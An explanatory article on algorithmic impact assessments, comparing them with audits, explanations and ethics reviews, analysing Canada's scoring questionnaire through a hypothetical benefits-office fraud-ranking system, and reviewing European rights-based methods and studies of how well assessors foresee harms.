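# Algorithmic impact assessment as an organisational control on AI

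## What an impact assessment is, and how it differs from an audit, an explanation and an ethics review

An algorithmic impact assessment (impact assessment for short) is a structured forecast of how an AI system may affect people. The organisation that builds or uses the system makes the forecast, or hires someone to do so, to help managers decide whether to go ahead and what to change beforehand. Most of the systems assessed help officials or companies make decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, offer a job interview or investigate a family.

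Impact assessment is older than AI. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the professional body for the wider field, defines it in its *General information* as a structured way to consider what a proposed action would mean for people and their environment while someone can still modify or abandon it. The timing matters as much as the method, because once an organisation has bought a system and trained its staff on it, a forecast can still lead to repairs, but the organisation has missed the cheapest time to change its plans.

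In practice, an impact assessment consists mostly of discussion and paperwork. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes assessors who use set questions, workshops, documents and conversations with developers to explore good and bad effects. They usually identify risks, rank them, plan how to reduce them, arrange to monitor them and communicate the results. If a risk looks too great, the plan can be to stop. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on impact assessment for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It recommends repeating the assessment from design through to the period after launch (ISO, 2025). Assessors name and rate impacts, which stand in for the harms that people might actually suffer.

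### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

An impact assessment is a control in the accountant's sense: a routine that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct a failure. This is different from controlling a powerful AI system by containing it technically. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, describes internal control in *An Introduction to Internal Control* as the rules, processes and procedures that help an organisation run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law.

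A preventive control, such as requiring two managers to sign every large payment, makes a failure less likely. A detective control, such as a monthly list of unusual payments, reveals that a failure has occurred or that a risk is growing. A corrective control puts the failure right, for instance by recovering the money. The University of Exeter's *Risk Control Types Guidance* tells managers that a detective control needs a corrective one to follow it. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells US federal agencies to put preventive controls first.

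An impact assessment mainly serves to prevent harm, but only if someone with the power to change the project reads it in time; otherwise, it is just a record of what the organisation foresaw.

### One benefits office, four instruments

Suppose a public benefits office receives 50,000 claims a year and has enough investigators to check 2,500 for fraud. Staff now pick the claims partly at random and partly on suspicion. A software company offers a program that scores and ranks every claim so that investigators can start at the top. The office withholds payment during a check, often for several weeks. The company is the system's provider, and the office, which would use it on people, is the deployer.

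Before the office buys anything, its project team carries out an impact assessment to predict how the program could affect different people, though some of the predictions will be wrong. An honest claimant near the top of the list could miss a month's rent. Seasonal workers, whose earnings vary, may resemble the claimants whom investigators used to suspect, and a program trained on old investigations may rank them higher. Investigators may come to trust the ranking more than the claimant's file. The team rates each of these possibilities and records what the office will do about it, perhaps by continuing to pay people during a check.

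An algorithmic audit tests the system, or its paperwork, against a stated criterion. Six months after launch, an auditor might take the office's records of claimants who turned out to be honest and compare how often the program sent seasonal workers for checking with how often it sent everyone else. The auditor would then check the gap against a limit set by equality law or the office's own policy. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2021), which compares AI ethics tools with older forms of assessment and audit, likewise describes auditing as examining evidence about an activity and then evaluating it against a standard. An office that deletes its scores each month therefore leaves the auditor very little to examine. The auditor also needs some distance from the project. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, accept a government body,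 a contractor or a special unit inside the organisation, so long as the audit runs independently of day-to-day management. An audit is internal if the organisation's own staff carry it out and external if outsiders do.

Suppose a claimant's payment stops and she asks why. An explanation gives her the reasons for that one output: her reported income changed three times in four months, and another claim lists the same bank account. If she holds the account jointly with her sister, she can show this and get her money. Explainability is the degree to which people can obtain true and usable explanations like this one. But the explanation covers only her own case. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this limit with "stop and frisk", the New York police practice of stopping and searching people on the street. The reasons for a single stop would not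 have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Similarly, every seasonal worker in the benefits queue could receive an accurate explanation without any of them learning how many seasonal workers were in it.

An ethics review is a judgment by people outside the project team on whether the project should go ahead, and on what conditions. For the benefits office, a review panel might ask whether a public body should rank poor people by suspicion at all. The panel could refuse the program even if it was accurate, treated all groups alike and came with good explanations of its results. It could also approve the program for a year on condition that no claimant loses payment before a person has read the file. The panel may well consult the impact assessment, which forecasts the program's effects but does not decide whether it should go ahead.

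| Instrument | Question | Timing | Evidence | Usual author | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What could happen to whom? | Before purchase or launch, and again after major changes | Project plans, answers to set questions, workshops, experience with similar systems | Project team at the provider or deployer | A forecast, with ratings and planned safeguards |
| Algorithmic audit | What does the system do, measured against a stated criterion? | Usually after launch | Inputs and outputs, logs, project documents | Internal audit unit, outside firm, regulator, researchers or journalists | Findings on whether the system meets the criterion |
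| Explanation | Why did the system give this output? | After a particular output | The model and the data about that case | Provider's software or deployer's staff | An account of the reasons, for the person affected or an official |
| Ethics review | Should the organisation use the system at all, and on what conditions? | Before approval, sometimes again later | The project proposal, often with the impact assessment | A committee outside the project team | Approval, conditions or refusal |

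### Why people confuse the terms

People use these terms much less consistently than the table does. The best-known attempt to sort them out is *Examining the Black Box*, published in 2020 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, a charity that lends volunteer data scientists to social causes. It draws on a literature review and interviews with experts from several disciplines, and concludes that people were using two terms for four different activities. It traces the confusion to the terms' separate histories.

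"Audit" has two meanings when applied to algorithms. The first comes from social science, where researchers have long sent employers identical job applications under different names and counted the replies. Computer scientists adapted this method by feeding chosen inputs to a system and comparing the outputs, usually from outside and without seeing the code. In the typology, this is a *bias audit*. It is narrow because the tester needs one specific hypothesis, for example that a program makes more mistakes about women than about men. The second meaning, more familiar outside these fields, comes from accounting, where an audit covers all of a company's books. The counterpart for algorithms is a *regulatory inspection*, a broad examination of whether a system complies with a law or norm. It covers the staff and procedures around the software as well as the software itself, and needs either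 the organisation's cooperation or a regulator with legal powers.

"Impact assessment" also has two meanings. In an *algorithmic risk assessment*, the people who build or commission a system forecast its effects before launch, as the benefits office does. An *algorithmic impact evaluation* takes place after launch and measures how the system affected a population. The typology's example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in 2016 began giving its child-welfare call screeners a computed risk score to help them choose which referrals to investigate. In 2018 researchers at Stanford compared outcomes before and after the change. Accuracy had improved moderately among referrals passed on for investigation and fallen slightly among those set aside. The researchers found no large or consistent differences across racial, ethnic or age groups. Other reviews of the tool disagree with one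 another, and some critics feared that the Stanford study would make scoring families seem respectable.

Other writers define these terms differently. Mökander and Floridi call an investigation into the effects of an algorithm's outputs an "impact audit", a label that would fit the Stanford study equally well. IAIA warns that some policy analysts use "impact assessment" to mean a check on whether a policy achieved its purpose. Even the Ada Lovelace Institute had changed its usage by 2023, when it described audits as something assessors can carry out as part of an impact assessment.

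For their comparison, Ayling and Chapman place assessment before use and audit after it, but they admit that the documents they studied do not keep to this rule. The rule is also hard to apply when an organisation repeats its assessment after launch, as ISO recommends. The kind of evidence separates the two more reliably than the date does. An assessor reasons about what is likely to happen next, while an auditor examines what the system has done or how people built it. If the benefits office promises the public an "impact assessment", it should therefore explain what it means. A forecast before purchase could still stop the purchase, but by the time of a study two years later, some real claimants would already have gone without their money.

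Even people who use "impact assessment" to mean a forecast don't fully agree on what one should contain. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) began with 181 documents and found 38 that gave practical guidance on assessing AI. Universities had produced 16 of them and public bodies nine; the rest came from companies, civil society and professional or standards bodies. The formats included short blog posts, spreadsheets and long manuals. The reviewers found some convergence but no full agreement on content, structure or implementation. They concluded that such assessments work best as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion, which is a modest role given that an office may base a decision about 50,000 claims on one.

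### From highways to algorithms

The oldest kind of impact assessment is environmental. According to IAIA's *What Is Impact Assessment?*, the idea arose in the 1960s from concern about the effects of human activity on health and surroundings, and the US National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970. Under the act, a federal agency that plans a project such as a highway must first write an environmental impact statement, which sets out what the project would do to the "quality of the human environment". Members of the public can contribute while the agency decides what to study, and again when there is a draft to review. The law requires this participation, although Ayling and Chapman note that practitioners have never quite agreed on what counts as participation.

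By the mid-1990s, officials in several countries had adapted the model to personal data and were writing privacy impact assessments. Britain's data protection regulator had published a handbook by 2007. European lawmakers then developed the method into the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The public lost much of its role as the method developed. Reisman and colleagues point out that organisations do not have to share these assessments with the public, and that the procedure has no built-in role for outside researchers.

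Reisman and colleagues' own proposal, which the AI Now Institute in New York published in April 2018, tried to bring the public back in. Earlier that year, in a post also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the institute had urged the idea on a task force that New York City was about to set up. The institute worried that public agencies were acquiring consequential software without anyone noticing. For example, the data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, so the city council had little occasion to see it. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted every automated decision system assessed before use, however the agency acquired it.

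Under their scheme, an agency first publishes a definition of an automated decision system that covers a tool for rating teachers but not a spell-checker. It then discloses each system it has or wants, and assesses each for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities. It also plans how to give outside researchers access, for instance within six months of launch. Vendors give up any claim to secrecy over test results and evidence of unequal effects. The public comments on all this before the agency commits itself. Anyone who finds the assessment inadequate can go to an oversight body and, if the agency does not fix the problems, to court. The agency repeats the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

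The scheme includes public comment because officials are poor at imagining effects on people unlike themselves. Reisman and colleagues cite a historically Black neighbourhood in Corpus Christi, Texas, where the environmental assessment for a highway did not identify that the road would cut residents off further. The residents reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. The case is evidence both for and against the environmental model, since that model already included public participation. Reisman and colleagues concede that the model has not solved environmental degradation, but say it has been credited with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed.

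Many later designers kept the form of an impact assessment but left out public participation. Ayling and Chapman collected 39 practical tools for AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 and classed 16 of them as impact assessments. All 16 used a checklist or questionnaire, the format that the Canadian government also chose for its departments. Ten included some kind of risk assessment. Only five had a process for participation, one called for an expert committee, and one called for a baseline study, meaning a record of conditions before the project begins. None measured change against such a baseline. Nearly all the assessment across the 39 tools was self-assessment, generally with no duty to publish the results. The study covers the design of English-language tools, not how organisations used them, and a small team did the coding. Still, the gap between the 16 tools that used a checklist or questionnaire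 and the one that called for a baseline study is too wide to put down to coding.

In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments in five fields (environment, human rights, data protection, privacy and public finance) and found ten components that recur in all of them. These include a source of legitimacy (such as a statute), a forum that can demand changes from whoever runs the system, public access to the documents, and public participation. The details vary a good deal between fields, and a designer may decide to let the public see very little. They argue, however, that wider access makes an assessment a stronger means of holding an organisation to account.

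Both omissions would show up quickly at the benefits office. If nobody had recorded how often staff picked honest claimants for checks under the old method, then a year after launch the office could count the honest claimants the program had sent to investigators, but could not tell whether the number had gone up or down. And if nobody asked claimants for comments, the team might rate a four-week delay in payment as a minor impact, when tenants on the list could have told them how soon landlords start sending letters about late rent.

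## How an assessment turns answers into a rating

If the benefits office rates a four-week delay in payment as a minor impact, the rating matters only if something depends on it. In Canada's federal government, many of a department's duties for an automated system depend on such ratings. Departments must answer a fixed questionnaire about any automated system that makes, or helps officials make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The answers add up to a score, which puts the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines, among other things, who must approve the system and whether a human has to make the final decision.

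The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires institutions to complete the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to about 97 institutions. It covers software that only gives an official a score to consider, and one of the guide's examples is estimating the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent. If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, it would therefore have to assess its ranking program even if an investigator decided every case.

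### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for other federal departments, publishes the scoring rules for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* on a page it last updated in May 2026. The tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risk. The risk answers add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to a *mitigation score* of at most 77.

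| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the people served, public scrutiny |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, ease of explanation, use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field of the decision, such as health or social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last |
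| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, bias, security |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Officials rate the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high" impact, and explain their choice in writing. They make the same choice for rights and freedoms, health, the environment, and a group that combines equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Other questions ask whether the effects are reversible and what could happen to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as an honest claimant near the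 top of the fraud list.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final results. Many mitigation questions begin with "Will you" at the design stage and with "Have you" or "Do you" before launch, so an early mitigation score can be based largely on promises.

The department deducts a flat 15% from its raw impact score if its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. A lower mitigation score leaves the raw impact score unchanged. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the office needs at least 62 points. The department then takes the resulting *current score* as a percentage of 169 to find the impact level.

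### From 53% to 45%

Suppose the benefits office scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 2 for the decision, 30 for impact and 28 for data. The total is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III (high impact).

For mitigation, the team answers that it will keep an audit trail, test its data for bias, complete a privacy assessment and give claimants a way to challenge decisions. These and similar answers bring it to 62 mitigation points, so it deducts 15% of its raw score of 90, or 13.5 points. The current score is 76.5, or 45%, which puts the program at Level II (moderate impact). The same deduction would lower any raw score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

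The duties attached to each level show what the office gains. The Government of Canada amended these duties on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the November 2024 draft of that amendment, in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
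| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons when refusing a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide; staff can override it | As Level I | A human decides | A human decides |
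| Staff training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the program | As Level I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Level II, no human has to make the final decision. The office could connect the program to its payment system so that a high rank automatically stops the money, but it would have to update the assessment if it did so after launch. Investigators would learn how to use the ranking, but the office would no longer have to keep teaching them how the underlying technology works. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also lists continuity plans for system outages only at Levels III and IV.

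The level also determines who must approve the software. At Level III the office would need permission from the head of the department, who also oversees other programs, while at Level II the assistant deputy minister who runs the benefits program can approve it. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no specific approval for a Level II system.

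After the drop, the office must still tell claimants about the program, analyse its effects on different groups, submit it to an outside expert and give reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit.

### Why officials use a score

An advantage of scoring is that two departments that give the same answers get the same level, however much their managers like the software. The published results can also show the points for each answer, so an outsider can check the addition and dispute a particular rating. This would be much harder with a committee's verdict of "moderate risk".

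A score also lets the government set stricter requirements for riskier systems. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two of the officials who oversee the questionnaire. One of them, Dawn Hall, said the scoring was an important way to link a system's risk level to the strictness of the requirements for using it. Without such a link, the government would have to either send every minor sorting tool to a committee of ministers or let serious systems through with a notice on a website.

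The online questionnaire is also relatively quick to complete. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions and asks for more written detail, but a department can still complete it for every system it plans. Assessing every system is less realistic when each assessment takes a specialist several months.

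These are good reasons to have some kind of score. Whether this one leads to consistency and proportion depends on the weights and on the people answering the questions.

### How much the impact questions count

Kaye reports that the Secretariat set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. Oddly, questions about the effects on people carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than questions about data, which carry 55.

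A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would have very high, irreversible and perpetual effects on rights, health and income. If it scored no points anywhere else, its total would be 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. The deduction for mitigation would bring that down to 26%, on the edge of Level I. A system with no points for impact and the worst possible score in every other area would score 117, or 69%, which is Level III.

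Real systems rarely look like either of these. A program with grave effects on people usually handles personal information too, and some of the data questions concern bias, which also affects people. If the benefits office gave the worst answers on impact and kept its other answers the same, its raw score would rise to 112, and the program would stay at Level III even after the deduction. Still, the formula is meant to match duties to consequences, so a program with the gravest consequences shouldn't need points from the data questions to rise above Level II.

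Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the weights work in practice. It covers a program for unemployment insurance, scored under an earlier version of the questionnaire. Staff often have to recalculate a claimant's benefit when they receive new information about earnings, and about 300,000 of these tasks arise each year. The program predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that officials can close the tasks that would leave the benefit unchanged and concentrate on the rest.

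The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I. Of these, 18 came from the questions on data and 9 from those on impact. Using data from several sources added four points, and connecting to other IT systems added another four. Officials rated the effect on claimants' economic interests "little to no impact", which added one point.

A higher rating might not have changed the score much. If the four possible answers are worth one to four points, as the single point for the lowest answer suggests, moving from "little to no" to "very high" adds three points, less than 2% of the current 169-point scale.

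The question about the type of decision has a similar weakness. Officials tick every field that applies, and in the unemployment insurance results, "social assistance" added one point. The current question has eight boxes and a maximum of eight points, so each box is probably still worth one. If so, a system with minor effects in several fields scores higher on this question than one that only cuts off disability benefits.

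### What earns the deduction

The benefits office gets no deduction for 61 mitigation points and the same full deduction for any score from 62 to 77. At the threshold, one point therefore determines whether a human must make the final decision about a claimant. In the earlier version, a department could earn one point by de-identifying personal information at any stage, which helps protect privacy but does not help a claimant who has missed her rent.

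The office can also earn points for things it has to do anyway. The directive requires every department to monitor outcomes and tell people how they can challenge a decision, whatever the impact level, and the mitigation section includes questions on both. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not change the level. But if the mitigation questions cover any of those measures, a department that counts them in its answers can start from a lower level.

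The office could skip consultation without changing its level, because the 37 questions on de-risking are worth 67 points, enough to qualify for the deduction by themselves. It would have to explain in writing why it hadn't consulted claimants, and readers of the published assessment could object.

### Answers that nobody knows, and answers that suit the department

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for the mitigation questions, since an office gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On the risk questions, however, a gap in the office's knowledge makes the system look safer.

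If the software company refuses to explain parts of its program that account for six of the office's 90 points, the raw score falls to 84, just under 50%. The office then reaches Level II without any safeguards, and would have received a worse rating if it had pressed the company for the facts. A few questions, including one about bias in the training data, let officials answer "unsure" and give a reason, which at least records the gap.

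Giving unknown answers the highest score until the answer is known would start almost every project at Level III or IV, because teams know so little at the beginning. A workable compromise would be to apply that rule only when the department repeats the questionnaire before launch. If an office still can't say how its software works at that point, that should count against it.

Even when officials know the facts, they are judging their own project. In the unemployment insurance assessment, they wrote that, at worst, the program might mark a claim as unchanged when the claimant was due a higher benefit. They still rated the economic impact "little to no" and answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable. They used the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to justify each of their ratings for rights, equality and how long the effects would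 last.

The department had some grounds for confidence. It reported that the program identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, that staff made random checks of claims in that group, and that officers would do the recalculation for anyone who enquired. But a claimant who doesn't know she is owed money has little reason to enquire. Another team could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "high", and consistent scoring does not help when two teams would answer the same question differently.

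Outside experts check the answers and confirm the level for any system rated Level II or higher. Level I systems need no such review, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I also avoids the experts best placed to notice the error.

Kaye objects more broadly that a score can itself create risks when people make errors or misinterpret it, especially if the tool comes with too little documentation and guidance. In the benefits office, a manager who sees only "45%, moderate impact" cannot tell that the program started at 53%, or that most of the mitigation points came from record-keeping.

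### Rating each right separately

Some European methods avoid the problem of adding up ratings by keeping each one separate. They are designed for fundamental rights impact assessments, which the EU AI Act will require of certain organisations using high-risk systems. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a May 2026 note from the European Commission's research directorate for researchers applying for EU funding. The note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

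Under this method, researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. They consider how likely harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair. They don't turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights, so a low rating for privacy can't offset a very high one for equal treatment.

On 7 October 2026 the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) released free software that follows a similar procedure. In *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, Rijo (2026) explains that the user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect and enters four risk ratings for each. The user then adds mitigation measures, and the program recalculates the remaining risk and produces a report as a PDF or Word file. The authority first presented the underlying model in January 2025, after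 a working group had tried it on four real cases.

The two methods have the same principal designer, Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, so their similarity is not independent evidence that the approach works. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out the elements of a model template. The Commission's note also criticises judging every right through a data protection assessment, arguing that data protection categories then hide the reasoning about the other rights. Canada's questionnaire is much broader than a data protection assessment, but its heaviest section is still on data.

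In a right-by-right assessment, the benefits office might give non-discrimination a very high rating because of the seasonal workers, access to social assistance a high rating, and data protection a low one. If the office kept paying people during checks, it could justify a lower rating for social assistance. De-identifying the data would not justify changing that rating or the one for non-discrimination. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, any safeguard that earns points can help lower the whole system's score.

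Rating each right separately still requires judgment. Someone has to combine likelihood and seriousness into a level for each right, and that person usually works for the organisation that wants the system. APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero says that very few experts know this field well, and suggests training the data protection officers many organisations already employ.

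Giving each right its own row doesn't make people fill in a form more thoughtfully. An official who pasted the same justification into three boxes of the Canadian questionnaire could do so just as easily in the Catalan software. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), produced by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that the temptation to reduce these assessments to a checklist is strong and dangerous.

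The larger difference is that a Canadian department that scores 53% knows who must approve its system, while a list with one very high rating, one high and one low doesn't settle who must. A manager who wants the software may then decide that two good safeguards are enough. One could combine the approaches by letting the highest rating for any single right set the level. The benefits office could then no longer lower its level with an audit trail or well-kept data. But most systems that decide about benefits put at least one right at serious risk, so many more of them would need approval from the head of a department or from ministers. Officials who wanted to avoid that would have a strong incentive to rate the risk "medium".

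## What an assessment can establish and what it misses

However the benefits office arrives at its ratings, by adding up points or by judging each right separately, the ratings alone protect nobody. Consider a seasonal worker whose claim the program ranks near the top, and who could miss a month's rent while investigators check it. The assessment spares her only if six things are true:

1. The harm is foreseeable from what people can know before launch.
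2. The assessors foresee it.
3. They record it candidly, in terms that a reader will recognise as harm to her.
4. Someone with authority over the project acts on the record.
5. The action works.
6. The system stays as the team assessed it.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so small weaknesses compound. If each of the six premises held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the assessment would prevent the harm about 53% of the time. At 80%, this would fall to about 26%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a process that seems reliable at every step can still fail to prevent many harms.

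The chain is a little too strict, because some safeguards prevent harms that nobody foresaw. If the office keeps paying everyone during checks, it protects a claimant who needs the money for medicine, even if the team only thought about rent.

### Whether anyone could foresee the harm

Software that ranks 50,000 claims affects people in scattered and uneven ways. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) explains that the word "impact" implies that the system caused something, and that causes are especially hard to establish for algorithms. An assessor has to compare what happens with the program to what happens without it. Before launch, the assessor must imagine what the program will do, and after launch, what would have happened without it. The seasonal worker might have missed her rent under the old method too, since investigators used to pick some claims on suspicion.

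But many harms follow from a system's purpose, and people can predict them without knowing anything about its code. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person when it makes a mistake, but can also discourage people from attending a protest when it works perfectly. Likewise, even if the benefits program ranked claims exactly as its designers intended, every honest claimant whom investigators checked would wait weeks for her money. If 1,500 of the 2,500 checks fell on honest people, 1,500 households would wait, and the team can calculate this before it buys anything.

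Harm is harder to foresee when it depends on how people adapt. A team assessing a system that ranks benefit claims for investigation may not guess that investigators will stop reading files once they trust the ranking, or that claimants will stop reporting small earnings. Harm is even harder to foresee for a general-purpose product such as a chatbot, because its makers don't know what people will use it for.

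### How well people foresee harms

Several experiments have tested whether forms and software help people think of harms. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students fill in existing templates during an 80-minute AI ethics class. The students worked in teams of three or four and played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team assessed an imaginary product, a lifelike video chatbot, using Canada's questionnaire, a template from the US government's CIO Council or one from Microsoft. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product and half as a tool for first-round job interviews.

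The students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, before and after the exercise, and half changed their choice. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some also began to mention people who would never use the product, such as workers it might replace.

The students' concerns depended partly on which template they used. Afterwards, five named stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which prompted them to consider it. Several who had used the US template, the only one with a question about under-18s, worried about children. A template can therefore help people foresee more harms, though perhaps only those its designers listed. The students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found parts of all three templates hard to apply. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and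 had no group that discussed the product without a template, so discussion may account for some of what the students noticed.

Software can also supply the prompts. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 people who work on AI products but are not privacy experts. Each assessed the privacy risks of either an assistant that summarises meetings or a social media feature that chooses who sees a post. Twelve used a plain template that defined 12 types of privacy risk. The other twelve followed the same steps with suggestions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. Participants had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan how to address them. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which tool each participant had used.

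On a six-point scale, the experts rated the risks identified by the group with the language model at 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, against 4.06 and 4.49 for the plain template. Random assignment and blind rating make this stronger evidence than the classroom study. However, participants found the two tools about equally useful, so people who produce a weaker assessment may not notice. Since everyone had a tool, the experiment can't measure how much the plain template helped.

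Teams carry out many assessments. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia designed an AI brainstorming aid with 28 people in five workshops, then tested it with 54 others in ten more. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams on each product could ask the aid, which used GPT-4.1, for hints, real incidents and help with grouping ideas.

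| Items the teams listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI help listed 48% more items, but benefits made up nearly half of the increase, and the number of risks rose by only a fifth. Outside raters found these teams' risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, most ratings barely differed. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often systemic and long-term, while those from the AI mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do.

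A single talkative group could have shifted these totals, since the study compared only three teams with three on the chatbot and two with two on the kidney system. The results may also be out of date. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so an aid built today might add more on a specialised subject like transplants.

After the chatbot workshops, teams that had used the AI aid were also less anxious than those that hadn't (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). The students in the classroom, by contrast, had become more worried. The workshops can't show whether teams were calmer because they had found good safeguards or because a long, well-organised list made the product look under control.

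Some evidence suggests that a report's organisation alone impresses readers. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, developed a report template over five versions with the help of 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. Eight practitioners and five experts then read two reports about the same meeting app, one in the new template and one in a conventional format. They judged the new one more complete and broader, although the contents were almost the same. The conventional report described the app's purpose in full sentences, sorted the risks and safeguards under different headings, and left out the list of benefits. Both reports contained the same risks, so better foresight about them can't explain the higher ratings.

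These experimenters measured almost only the list of harms and safeguards (its length, variety, plausibility or completeness) and the feelings of the people who wrote it. None of them measured how many harms were prevented, or even correctly predicted. Measuring prediction would require two scores. *Precision* is the share of listed harms that later occur, and *recall* is the share of harms that occur that were on the list. If the benefits team lists 20 harms and the program causes ten, five of which were on the list, precision is 25% and recall is 50%.

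When experts rate a risk as plausible or relevant, they are roughly estimating precision. They can say much less about recall, since raters can't mark a list down for omitting a harm they haven't thought of either. Recall matters more to the claimant. Precision can also mislead, because a harm that the office foresaw and prevented would count as a false prediction. One way to avoid this problem would be to give assessors the original plans of systems that have already caused harm, without telling them what happened, and see how much of the harm they predict.

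### Deciding which systems to assess

Some impact assessments never get written because someone decides that the system doesn't need one. Under the EU AI Act, the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on whether a system counts as high-risk. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of one large international company classified AI systems under the Act. The employees answered questions in a web tool, which then classified their systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk, low-risk or outside the Act.

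Researchers watched eleven of the users work with the tool. In a follow-up questionnaire, only half agreed they felt confident using it by themselves. Users often struggled to tell whether their software met the legal definition of an AI system, or whether it was a "safety component", a term that some other EU laws define differently. Several misread the question about prohibited practices because they thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for.

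The other 67 used the tool alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether other EU legislation requires an outside body to assess the product. Answering it might have required detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws.

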